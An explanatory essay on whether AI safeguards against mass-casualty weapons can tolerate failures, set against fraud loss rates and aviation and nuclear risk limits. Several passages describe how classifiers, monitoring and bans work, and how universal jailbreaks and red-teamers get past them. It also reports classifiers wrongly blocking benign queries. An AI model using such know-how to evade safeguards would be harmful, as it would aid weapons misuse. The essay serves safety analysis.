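# Must safeguards against AI-assisted mass-casualty weapons almost never fail? Tolerated loss rates, single catastrophes and repeated detection

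## How AI services try to stop weapons misuse, and what counts as a failure

AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject, and some of that knowledge would help someone build a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people. The companies that run these services therefore put misuse safeguards around the underlying model, meaning any measures that stop or catch people who use the service to cause harm. The weapons at issue are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Chemical and biological weapons get most of the attention. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explained in its February 2026 risk report that knowledge can greatly speed up their development, whereas radiological and nuclear projects depend more on access to materials.

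No safeguard against weapons misuse works every time. Banks try to limit fraud and email providers try to limit spam, but neither expects the rate to reach zero. Whether an AI developer can likewise accept some failures in its safeguards against mass-casualty weapons depends partly on what counts as a failure. It could be one answer that should have been blocked, one would-be attacker who gets everything they need, or one attack.

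AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) reports that during 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped claiming that their strongest models lacked dangerous biological capabilities and began to rely on safeguards instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company treats a model it released in September 2026 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It rates the catastrophic risk that remains with protections in place as low but not negligible.

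### Uplift and attempts

An answer about a dangerous subject causes harm only if someone acts on it, so developers focus on uplift. Uplift is how much access to the AI system raises a person's chance of causing harm. Nobody can measure this directly for weapons, so developers use indirect measures. In one controlled trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with internet access but no Claude scored 25% on the graders' rubric, while those with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. Every participant's plan still had critical failures.

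Expert ratings are even less precise. Anthropic asked specialists to score the September 2026 model's uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist gave it a 0.

An attempt is one actor's whole effort to build and use a weapon, which may involve many queries over weeks or months. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, counting only efforts by novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) similarly assumes that a non-expert needs dozens of queries spread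 over weeks if not months. The length of an attempt matters because each query gives the service another chance to detect it.

### One query on its way through the service

Clymer and colleagues describe a fictional developer with the safeguards they expect leading companies to use. Its system is a convenient example of how a company might handle a user's request for help with a step in making a known biological agent.

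In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a service verifies a user's identity before granting access. A banned user will then have trouble opening another account and may draw suspicion by trying.

The query first goes to an input classifier, a separate model that labels requests as harmful or acceptable. If it labels the request harmful, the service immediately rejects it and logs the incident. The decision is based on the request alone because the assistant has not yet started its response.

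A request that passes reaches the assistant, which its developer has trained to refuse help with weapons. Trained refusal is the oldest of these layers, but it is unreliable. Anthropic noted in 2025 that most AI models then available had widely known ways around it.

If the assistant writes an answer, an output classifier examines it together with the request, so it can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. If it detects misuse, the service again blocks and logs the exchange. The user's experience after a block varies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a triggered classifier visibly switches the conversation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

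All of this has to happen while the user waits, at a cost the company can bear on every query, including harmless ones. The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to the company's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Offline monitoring reviews conversations afterwards, so it can use larger and slower classifiers. It requires stored conversations, and Mowshowitz mentions that users of Fable must accept 30 days of data retention.

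People then take over from the automated checks. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, would have subject experts read perhaps the most suspicious 1% of queries to a special biology service. Under Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests first loses access temporarily, then receives a warning, then a ban. If the logged incidents are egregious enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. Only that report can lead to action against someone who already has the answers.

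Classifiers don't check every query. Anthropic manually vets and exempts customers whose legitimate work requires it, and disclosed in February 2026 that one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 such exemptions. Other gaps are mistakes, such as the one covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report that the blocking classifiers did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

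### Jailbreaks and false alarms

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks work on only some requests, but a universal jailbreak works on nearly any request. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because a person who has one doesn't need to find a new way past the safeguards for each question.

The gap between the two was clear in a public challenge Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Their answers also tended to contain less detail than an unguarded model gives, though Anthropic concedes that contestants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed. *Constitutional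 Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later design that red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking. None found a universal jailbreak that drew highly detailed answers to every target question, which is good evidence that such a jailbreak is hard to find but doesn't prove that none exists.

Developers also try to fix weaknesses in their safeguards faster than attackers can use them. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch criminal markets for others. Once it knows of a jailbreak, it can retrain the classifiers on variations of it. In a test of this method, Anthropic cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

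The same retraining also raised the share of questions that the classifiers wrongly blocked on one set of advanced biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. This is the false positive rate, the share of legitimate queries or accounts that a monitor flags, and it limits how strict any layer can be. For example, a reader who commented on AI Lab Watch's post had asked Claude how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, and the reply broke off in mid-sentence, apparently because its wording had set off the biology filter.

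### Blocking and detecting

The layers block dangerous answers and detect the users who ask for them, though detection may come after the service has given some answers. A user who is only blocked can rephrase the request and try again, but detection without blocking lets the information out, and someone must then act on the alarm in time to prevent harm.

Detection and blocking can reinforce each other, for example when detection makes later blocking stricter. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

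Companies have not developed blocking and detection equally, and most published test results concern blocking. In May 2025 Anthropic listed offline monitoring among its protections against weapons misuse, but by February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring after finding it was not "actionable enough to prioritize". The company still detected misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic's threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven areas of harm. Anthropic passed information to authorities where it thought this appropriate. According to WDBO, a news outlet, the cases included unnamed actors who tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. These are only the cases Anthropic found, so they don't show how many it missed.

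### Three failure rates

The miss rate per query is the share of harmful queries that the safeguards neither block nor flag. Laboratories can estimate it, at least for known attacks. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested its classifiers on successful jailbreaks that outside testers had used against an earlier version, and the classifiers blocked 98.3% of them. The remaining 1.7% is an upper limit on the miss rate for that set, since later monitoring might have flagged some of what got through. A determined attacker with a new method could get a much larger share of harmful queries past the safeguards.

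The escape rate per attempt is the share of attempts in which someone gets all the help they need before anyone detects them. The annual success frequency is the expected number of AI-assisted attacks that succeed in a year. It depends on the escape rate, how many people try, and everything that can still go wrong in the laboratory and afterwards.

Safeguards can miss most harmful queries and still keep successful attacks rare. In a hypothetical example, safeguards miss 90% of harmful queries, each independently of the others. Ten people a year attempt an attack, each needs 50 answers, and a single flagged query is enough for the service to identify the person and for the police to stop them. About 0.5% of attempts would then escape detection. Even if all of those led to successful attacks, there would be 0.05 attacks a year, or an average of one every twenty years.

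Different invented figures give the opposite result. Suppose the safeguards miss only 1% of harmful queries, but a thousand people try each year and each needs a single answer. About ten of them will get it. So a miss rate is a poor measure of the danger unless we also know how many queries an attempt takes and how many attempts there are.

### Two positions

On one view, safeguards must almost never fail because a single success is intolerable. One engineered outbreak could do more harm than a company might save by tolerating a few losses, and no one can reverse that harm. Anthropic supplies much of the reasoning for this view, though it does not demand perfection of its own safeguards. It holds that even a modest increase in the risk of such an attack deserves high priority, because defences against biological weapons are hard to build and the attack may come without early warning. People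 who take this view want safeguards that can block skilled and persistent attackers, since an alarm raised after the attacker has the crucial answer may come too late.

Redwood Research has argued the opposing view, that imperfect safeguards can suffice because a service gets many chances to detect an attempt. It made this argument when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current models and jailbreaks worked on both. Its proposal assumes a would-be bioterrorist needs at least hundreds of queries, possibly thousands. The service has to catch only one of them to ban the user and refer the case to the FBI, and identity checks make it hard to start again under another name. Redwood Research would test these safeguards by having red teams submit about 50 varied weapons queries, and would accept them only if the teams were very likely to be caught at some point.

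Much of the disagreement depends on how much help an attacker needs. Redwood Research concedes that one to thirty very good answers might be dangerous, though it thinks this unlikely. Anthropic is also unsure whether a novice could quickly get a strong plan from a model and then carry it out over the following months without consulting the model again.

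## Why fraud and spam defenders accept some losses

Card companies, online shops and mail providers could stop more abuse, but they don't because further measures would cost them more than the abuse prevented. Whether an AI developer can reason the same way about weapons depends on why this tradeoff works for fraud and spam.

### How a firm arrives at its rate

A managed loss rate is a level of successful abuse that a defender accepts because reducing it further would cost more than it saves. Firms usually express it as a share of activity, such as the cents lost to fraud for every $100 spent. A loss counts as managed only if the defender had a further measure available, knew roughly what it would achieve, and decided against it.

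Suppose an online shop is considering a stricter payment rule (the figures are invented). The rule would stop 200 more $50 frauds a month, saving $10,000. It would also refuse 2,000 legitimate payments, each worth $6 of margin, losing $12,000. The shop would end up $2,000 a month worse off, so it accepts the fraud.

Calculating per payment gives the same answer. About 9% of the 2,200 payments the rule would refuse are frauds. The shop gains $6 from each good payment it accepts and loses $50 from each fraud, so it breaks even when the share of frauds is 6 ÷ (6 + 50), or about 11%. Since 9% is below that, the shop makes more by accepting all 2,200 payments than by refusing them. In general, the break-even share is the margin on a good payment divided by the sum of that margin and the loss per fraud.

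A shop can go through its possible rules this way, starting with those that catch the most fraud for each good customer refused, and stop when the next rule would cost more than it saves. The remaining fraud divided by total sales is the shop's managed loss rate. The shop doesn't have to choose this rate in advance, and the rate changes when the costs change. If better software could stop the same 200 frauds while refusing only 1,500 good payments, the cost would fall to $9,000 and the shop should adopt the rule.

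Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and technology, argues in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022) that businesses should accept some fraud. He says a fraud director's target of zero would be as silly as a marketing director's plan to spend nothing on marketing. A business could eliminate fraud by trusting nobody, but then it could not sell to strangers. If a shop vetted sneaker buyers as thoroughly as companies vet their accountants, it would lose almost no sneakers to fraud but would sell very few.

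Real checks involve the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Asking for a billing address helps a shop spot stolen cards, but each extra checkout field tends to reduce completed purchases. Letting customers buy without an account increases both sales and fraud.

McKenzie also observes that businesses with high margins tolerate more fraud, and the break-even formula explains why. Imagine a $50 software subscription that costs $5 to supply. The seller gains $45 from an honest buyer and loses $5 to a thief, so it should accept an order unless the chance of fraud exceeds 90%. For a $50 gadget that costs $47.50 to supply, the limit is 5%. (Both examples ignore fees and penalties.)

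A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that the optimal amount of fraud is zero and that only the amount of defence needs to be optimised. This leads to the same decisions as saying that some fraud is optimal, but the reader's wording is more careful. The shop wants the honest sales and gains nothing from the fraud itself, so it would choose to have no fraud if perfect defence were free.

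A more serious problem is that the shop in the example counts only its own losses. A software seller that tolerated fraud in most of its orders would leave banks and cardholders to sort out the disputes. McKenzie accepts that regulation has a role where firms can "spend other people's risk budgets". In card payments, the card networks perform much of that role by limiting how much fraud a merchant may have.

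### What card networks and mail providers tolerate

Card fraud took 6.43 cents of every $100 spent worldwide in 2024, or $33.41 billion, according to the Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). The Nilson Report projects that annual losses will reach $48.50 billion by 2034, but that spending will grow faster, which would lower the rate to about 5.7 cents. Its publisher sees the trend as evidence that criminals are no longer outpacing the people who fight them. An industry that manages its loss rate can count a year as a success even when total losses rise.

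Fraud on British cards cost about 5.7p per £100 spent in 2025, down from 8.4p in 2016, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, so thieves got about 30% of the money they tried to take. The loss rate stays low mainly because nearly all spending is honest, so it is a poor guide to a determined thief's chance of success.

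Fraud rates also differ between kinds of card and between countries. Large US banks' debit cards had fraud losses of 17.6 cents per $100 in 2023, up from 7.8 cents in 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. Losses were $3.13 on prepaid cards and under 7 cents on payments over networks that traditionally require a PIN. The Kansas City Fed estimates losses on in-person payments at about 1 cent per $100 in Australia and 0.7 cents in the European Economic Area, well below the rate for US debit cards. Gaps this large suggest that some places tolerate fraud they could prevent, though criminals may simply target some countries more than others.

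Visa (2025) sets a ceiling on the ratio of a merchant's fraud reports and disputes to its settled transactions. Visa calculates the ratio monthly and counts only reports and disputes on payments made without the card present. In April 2026 the ceiling fell from 2.2% to 1.5% in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region. It applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. A single fraud can add both a report and a dispute, so a ratio of 1.5% does not mean that 1.5% of sales were fraudulent.

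A merchant that breaches the ceiling more than once in a year pays $8 for each report or dispute, according to a help page, *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. This fee can change whether a stricter payment rule is worth adopting. If the invented shop owed the fee and each fraud led to both a report and a dispute, its loss per fraud would rise from $50 to $66. The stricter rule would then save $13,200 and still cost $12,000, so the shop would adopt it.

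Mastercard tolerates some fraud and gives merchants time to reduce it. PayPal's *Excessive Fraud Merchant Program* explains that Mastercard acts when a merchant's fraud chargebacks, which are payments reversed because of fraud, reach both $50,000 in a month and 0.5% of the previous month's number of sales. A merchant that stays at 0.4% is never fined under this programme. Merchants that process fewer than 1,000 Mastercard sales a month, or that put enough of their payments through an extra identity check, are exempt. For merchants that are not exempt and exceed the limits, there is no fine in the first month and a $500 fine in the second, and the monthly fine reaches $100,000 from the nineteenth month.

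Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. If both figures are right, up to about 10,000 unwanted messages a minute still get through, or 14 million a day across all users. The percentage is Google's own, and a provider can count the spam it missed only if someone later identifies it. Most of those messages take the recipient a second to delete. Missing a job offer because it went to the spam folder can do much more harm, so a filter that caught the last 0.1% by discarding more real mail would serve most people worse.

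### What makes the method sound

The shop's calculation relies on averages, which are a good guide only under certain conditions. Card fraud meets most of those conditions, though not perfectly.

The losses are small. The average case of card fraud in Britain cost £158 in 2025. One such loss doesn't endanger a bank or a large shop, so either can tolerate being wrong about any particular payment. Tolerating mistakes is harder when a single loss could ruin whoever bears it. A certain loss of $50 and a 1% chance of losing $5,000 have the same average, but a trader with $3,000 in the bank can't treat them alike, because losing $5,000 would close the business before later profits could make up for it.

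Writing off a small loss is also cheaper than pursuing the thief. In *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, McKenzie compares an $80 online order with the $100,000 and 18 months that a business might spend taking the thief to court. Banks must legally report suspicious activity, but in practice they respond to ordinary card fraud by issuing a refund and a new card.

The losses are also numerous and nearly independent, which makes the total predictable. British banks recorded 3.78 million cases of card fraud in 2025. If those cases were independent, chance would typically move the yearly count by about its square root, roughly 2,000 cases or 0.05%. The count rose by 11%, so many cases must share causes. UK Finance points to criminals who trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes, a method that works on one customer after another. The payments company Adyen found that 5% of identities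 accounted for 58% of fraud by value, as reported in American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats*. Still, Britain's annual card losses stayed between £524 million and £672 million for a decade, a range that a bank can budget for.

A total that depends on a few enormous cases is much harder to budget for, because one year's total is a poor guide to the next. Reported fraud and economic crime in Britain rose sharply to £5.5 billion in 2025, largely because of a small number of very large cases, according to BDO's *FraudTrack 2026* (2026).

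Fraud victims can be repaid. British banks refund almost all card fraud, and US debit rules build part of the expected cost into the price of a payment by letting large banks charge merchants a fee that includes 0.05% of each transaction. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *MPC Hill Blast* describes that 0.05% as advance payment for the average bank's fraud losses. The coalition lobbies for merchants, who want lower fees. Refunds work because the victim lost money, which can be returned, though UK Finance acknowledges that they don't undo the hassle or distress.

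In the United States, cardholders' share of debit fraud losses at large banks rose from less than 1.8% in 2011 to 21.8% in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve. Merchants bore about half of the losses in 2023, and banks bore the remaining 28%. A bank that bears only part of the losses has less reason to prevent them, so it may accept a higher loss rate than its customers would choose.

Defenders also need to notice losses quickly. A cardholder who spots a strange payment can call the bank, which cancels the card before the thief uses it again. Investment and romance scams can take much longer to discover. Victims authorise the payments themselves, often starting with small amounts, and UK Finance says they can take years to realise what has happened. Payments that victims were tricked into making cost an average of about £2,300 per case in 2025, and losses from them rose by 19% while card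 losses barely changed. Slow discovery is one reason for these losses, and another is that victims who trust a scammer tend to ignore their bank's warnings.

Finally, defenders learn something from each loss. In *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, published in the newsletter Bits about Money, McKenzie describes past fraud as tuition and puts the financial industry's bill at tens of billions of dollars or more. Banks can share what they learn. In 2025 UK Finance's intelligence unit passed 2.8 million compromised card numbers to the banks that had issued them, so the banks could protect the cardholders before thieves took their money.

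Criminals learn as well. Chips made cards harder to copy, and British losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. The Federal Reserve reports that thieves in the United States responded to chips by moving from shops to online payments. In Britain, passcodes helped reduce the average loss per case of online card fraud from £300 to £132 over about a decade, but the number of cases more than doubled. Learning from losses keeps the loss rate under control only if defenders adapt at least as fast as thieves.

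### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Finance also has losses that nobody manages as a rate. By January 2016 hackers were inside the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. In February they used its access to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions, to order 35 transfers totaling about $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

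The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. A bank queried one transfer of $20 million to Sri Lanka because of a misspelled name, and Bangladesh Bank got that money back. The other $81 million reached accounts at a bank in Manila, and most of it soon disappeared into casinos.

By the standards of card fraud, the defenders did well in the Bangladesh Bank theft. They stopped or recovered about 91% of the money the thieves tried to take, compared with the 70% that British banks manage for unauthorised fraud. But the bank still lost $81 million. A typical fraud on the US debit networks that traditionally require a PIN costs $128, so it would take about 630,000 of them to lose as much.

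Most of the other conditions were not met either. The thieves needed only one successful break-in, and the same approach could work against other banks with weak security. The theft ran across weekends and a public holiday in three countries, so Bangladesh Bank's requests to stop the payments reached Manila too late. The New York Fed had received properly authenticated instructions and, unlike a card issuer, did not refund the money. Bangladesh Bank recovered about $15 million from the Philippines that year and later sued the Manila bank for the rest.

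Banks learned from the theft but did not want to suffer another like it. SWIFT responded with mandatory security controls and required every bank on its network to confirm each year that it met them. Visa sets a ceiling on fraud, lets each merchant decide how to get below it, and charges the merchant for any fraud above it. SWIFT instead prescribes precautions that every bank must take, whether or not it has ever lost money, and sets no acceptable number of central bank thefts.

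Even so, banks kept sending large payments through SWIFT without holding every order for telephone confirmation, which would have prevented more thefts but slowed a great deal of legitimate business. They still weighed costs against risk, but with much stricter minimum precautions and no loss budget. Bangladesh Bank could also survive the loss, since the theft took roughly 0.3% of its reserves of about $28 billion.

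### Five conditions for a managed loss rate

Someone who proposes a managed loss rate for another kind of harm should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Could whoever bears the worst single loss absorb it and carry on?
2. Are losses frequent enough to measure, and independent enough that one successful method won't cause a great many at once?
3. Can someone compensate the victims, and has someone committed to doing so?
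4. Will the defender notice each loss soon enough to limit the damage and stop the next one?
5. Do defenders learn enough from each loss to keep up with attackers?

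## The argument that one success is too many

Mass-casualty weapons fail most of the five tests for a managed loss rate. One argument goes further and concludes that AI safeguards must almost never fail. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. One successful attack could kill a very large number of people, and nobody could reverse it.
2. Nobody can insure such a loss, average it out over many cases or write it off as a lesson.
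3. The safeguards on AI services are a main barrier to such an attack.
4. One failure of those safeguards is enough for an attack to succeed.

On this argument, the miss rate per query must be close to zero. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI safeguards are a main barrier and whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Losses that nobody can write off

Bangladesh Bank could absorb its loss, but an engineered outbreak could kill people all over the world who had never used an AI service. The company involved could pay their families until its money ran out, but it couldn't undo the deaths the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment.

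Ordinary products also cause irreversible deaths, and people accept them. People still fly, for example, even though airliners sometimes crash. But a crash kills few people beyond those on board, whereas an infection can keep spreading after the attack. A better objection is that most attacks would do far less harm than the worst case, so the worst case exaggerates the harm from one success. This is plausible for a typical attack, but the average harm also depends on how rare the worst cases are.

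Averaging works badly here because there are far fewer cases than in card fraud. If AI-assisted attacks happened at random once every ten years on average, there would be a 37% chance of none in a given decade, so a decade without attacks would be weak evidence of safety. The attacks also might not be independent, since several attackers could use the same universal jailbreak.

The claim about lessons is too strong. Defenders can learn from failures that fall short of a catastrophe, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm for this purpose. AI developers already retrain their classifiers on jailbreaks that testers find. But unlike banks, which can tolerate some successful frauds and learn from them, AI developers have to learn almost everything from attempts that fail. They can learn from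 an attempt only if they notice it, and the attackers who matter most may go unnoticed.

### What expected loss can settle

Cost-benefit reasoning still applies to catastrophes. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and a new safeguard would cut its annual probability from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $1 million a year. A company should adopt it if it costs $300,000 a year, but if it costs $20 million a year, the company could probably prevent more harm by spending the money on something else.

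The online shop reasoned about fraud in the same way, but its threshold for action was far higher. A shop with $1 million in monthly sales would save only $10 a month by cutting its fraud rate by 1 in 100,000, so it could reasonably ignore the difference.

Saving $1 million a year would not cover a catastrophe with an expected loss of $1 million a year. After a century, the fund would hold $100 million before interest, a thousandth of the damage. The calculation also doesn't show who would pay. A developer that would go bankrupt after paying the first few billion dollars may buy too little protection, just as a bank may if it bears only part of its fraud losses.

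Expected loss also treats one accident with 1,000 deaths the same as 1,000 accidents with one death each. Some advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, wanted to give the single accident more weight. In 1980 they proposed a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2 for early deaths, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Used as an exponent, this makes an accident with 1,000 early deaths count as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000. The advisers also suggested spending up to $5 million to avert each weighted death. At that rate, it would be worth spending up to about $20 billion to prevent the one large accident and up to $5 billion to prevent all 1,000 small ones.

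The goals the NRC adopted in 1986 did not include this extra weight. Even the advisers' version treated a catastrophe as a finite loss, so some precautions would still have cost too much.

### Heavy tails and uncertain probabilities

A harm is heavy-tailed if its probability falls so slowly with size that rare, enormous events account for much of the average loss. A credit limit caps the loss from any one stolen card, but an outbreak has no known cap below the number of people alive.

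The table gives two invented patterns. In both, an event that kills about 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. As the death toll rises, the probability falls faster in one pattern than in the other.

| Deaths in one event | Annual chance if ten times the deaths is ten times rarer | Expected deaths a year | Annual chance if ten times the deaths is five times rarer | Expected deaths a year |
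|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 25,000 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 125,000 | 8 |

If attacks that kill ten times as many people are ten times rarer, attacks of every size contribute equally to expected deaths, and the total depends on how large the largest possible attack is. If they are only five times rarer, the largest attacks account for 8 of every 15 expected deaths, even though most attacks are far smaller. A defender who judged the danger from the smaller attacks would miss most of it. If they were a hundred times rarer, the smallest attacks would account for about 90% of expected deaths and the largest would hardly matter.

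There is too little data on AI-assisted attacks to show which pattern applies. Koessler and colleagues note that estimates of AI risk must therefore rely mostly on modelling and expert judgment, and that the risk of unlikely, high-impact events is generally hard to estimate.

Uncertainty about the probability usually raises the expected loss as well. An analyst might be 90% confident that the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million, but think there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than the estimate the analyst favours, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility the analyst thinks is probably wrong. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the expected loss is about $10 million a year instead of $100,000.

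Under its 1986 policy, the NRC also uses averages of this kind (mean estimates) to compare reactors with its safety goals. The policy adds that using a mean doesn't remove the need to understand the uncertainties behind it.

A precaution is worth only as much as the risk it removes, so the argument doesn't justify near-perfect control over everything that might contribute to a catastrophe. Microbiology textbooks might contribute to one, for example, but few people want near-perfect control over who reads them. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to measure the increase in risk that AI causes, in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Heavy tails make each small increase in probability more harmful, but they aren't evidence that an AI model causes a large increase.

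### Small numbers instead of zero

Industries whose failures can kill many people at once set very low but nonzero limits on the probability of those failures. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition should have an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. The FAA intends this limit to be low enough that a given condition is not expected to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type.

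The number comes from accident statistics. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, about four accidents per 10 million flight hours were due to aircraft systems, and the aim was to reduce that to less than one. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed only a hundredth of the total, or 1 in a billion per hour. If all 100 were exactly at the limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one such accident a year.

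American reactor safety goals limit accidents per year of one reactor's operation, or reactor-year. Core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at these limits would have core damage about once a century and a large release about once every 10,000 years.

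NRC staff tried to define a "large release" but found that any definition made the large-release goal far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve. They gave up the attempt in 1993. The NRC later adopted a guideline of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years for large early releases, which happen before people nearby can evacuate.

An organisation can aim for zero accidents while designing for a small chance of one. A vote record from NRC (2000) mentions "zero reactor accidents" as a performance measure in the agency's strategic plan, and also discusses a core damage goal of 1 in 10,000. Zero is a reasonable hope for any given year, but engineers need a nonzero target to calculate, for example, how thick a wall must be.

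Neither industry requires every component to be as reliable as the whole system. The FAA gives an example of a catastrophe that needs two failures, one of which may go unnoticed. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is already present, and a 1 in a million chance of the second failure per flight hour, the chance of both is 1 in a billion per flight hour. The second component can therefore fail a thousand times as often as the catastrophe occurs.

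The FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, with narrow exceptions such as physically implausible failures. Manufacturers must therefore usually add another barrier instead of trying to perfect the first. The FAA also counts several failures as one if nobody can show that they are independent. By that standard, a universal jailbreak that defeated a model's trained refusals and both of its classifiers would be a single failure.

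Koessler and colleagues propose using similar limits for AI. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be, such as a maximum annual chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold, which AI companies use more often, is the level of ability at which a company adds safeguards to a model. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies choose risk thresholds first and use them to set capability thresholds. Companies would then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an attack. Clymer and colleagues likewise state their safety target as expected harm below a threshold, with no fixed limit on missed queries.

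Other industries share no single limit that could be copied. For events that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. British regulators accept a risk of 1 in a million a year from transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators treat 1 in a billion as unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels.

One difficulty is deciding what a limit covers. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast from rocket launches. They replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which allows about the same total risk. Similarly, a limit for one AI model would have to be stricter than a limit for all models combined.

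Many industries set two limits on risk. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable regardless of cost. Between the limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Below the lower limit, it need do no more. In the $100 billion example, a company whose risk fell between the limits might have to buy the safeguard even if it cost somewhat more than $1 million a year.

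These precedents mostly concern accidents. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events it analyzes. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, though it intended to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. An AI developer can't multiply failure rates as confidently as an aircraft manufacturer can, because attackers look for the weakest point and return to it.

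### Barriers outside the AI service

The strongest objection to treating AI safeguards as a main barrier is that an attacker faces many other obstacles. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and must avoid attention while they work. In Anthropic's planning trial, even the participants who had a model without safeguards produced plans with critical failures.

If these obstacles stop 99 of every 100 people who escape an AI service's safeguards and get all the help they want, only one escape in 100 will lead to an attack. Society could then tolerate an escape rate 100 times higher than if the safeguards were the only barrier, with the same number of attacks each year.

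That calculation assumes the obstacles are equally effective against everyone, which they probably aren't. Someone who already has a laboratory and the training to use it has overcome most of them and may lack only the necessary knowledge. For that person, AI safeguards are a main barrier. AI could also weaken the other obstacles by helping people solve practical problems, but showing how much this helps a novice would require laboratory trials.

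The reactor goals suggest a reason to strengthen several barriers at once. The NRC's advisers wanted separate limits for preventing core damage and for containing a release after it. Partly because of earthquakes and sabotage, they doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that core damage was much rarer than once in 10,000 reactor-years. An AI developer that claimed a miss rate of 1 in a million against determined attackers would have similar trouble proving it.

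Another objection is that a would-be attacker can use a different model. The safeguards in Redwood Research's proposal don't help at all with open-source models, as its author concedes in a LessWrong discussion, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*. He suggests keeping dangerous models closed until defences against biological weapons are strong enough, or until other steps in making such weapons are difficult enough.

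Blocking an answer on one company's service prevents little if an openly available model offers the same help, but a company's newest model may be able to do more than the open ones. Companies could also use this argument too freely. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts on its competitors' future models when estimating the risk it adds, all of them may behave recklessly because they expect the others to.

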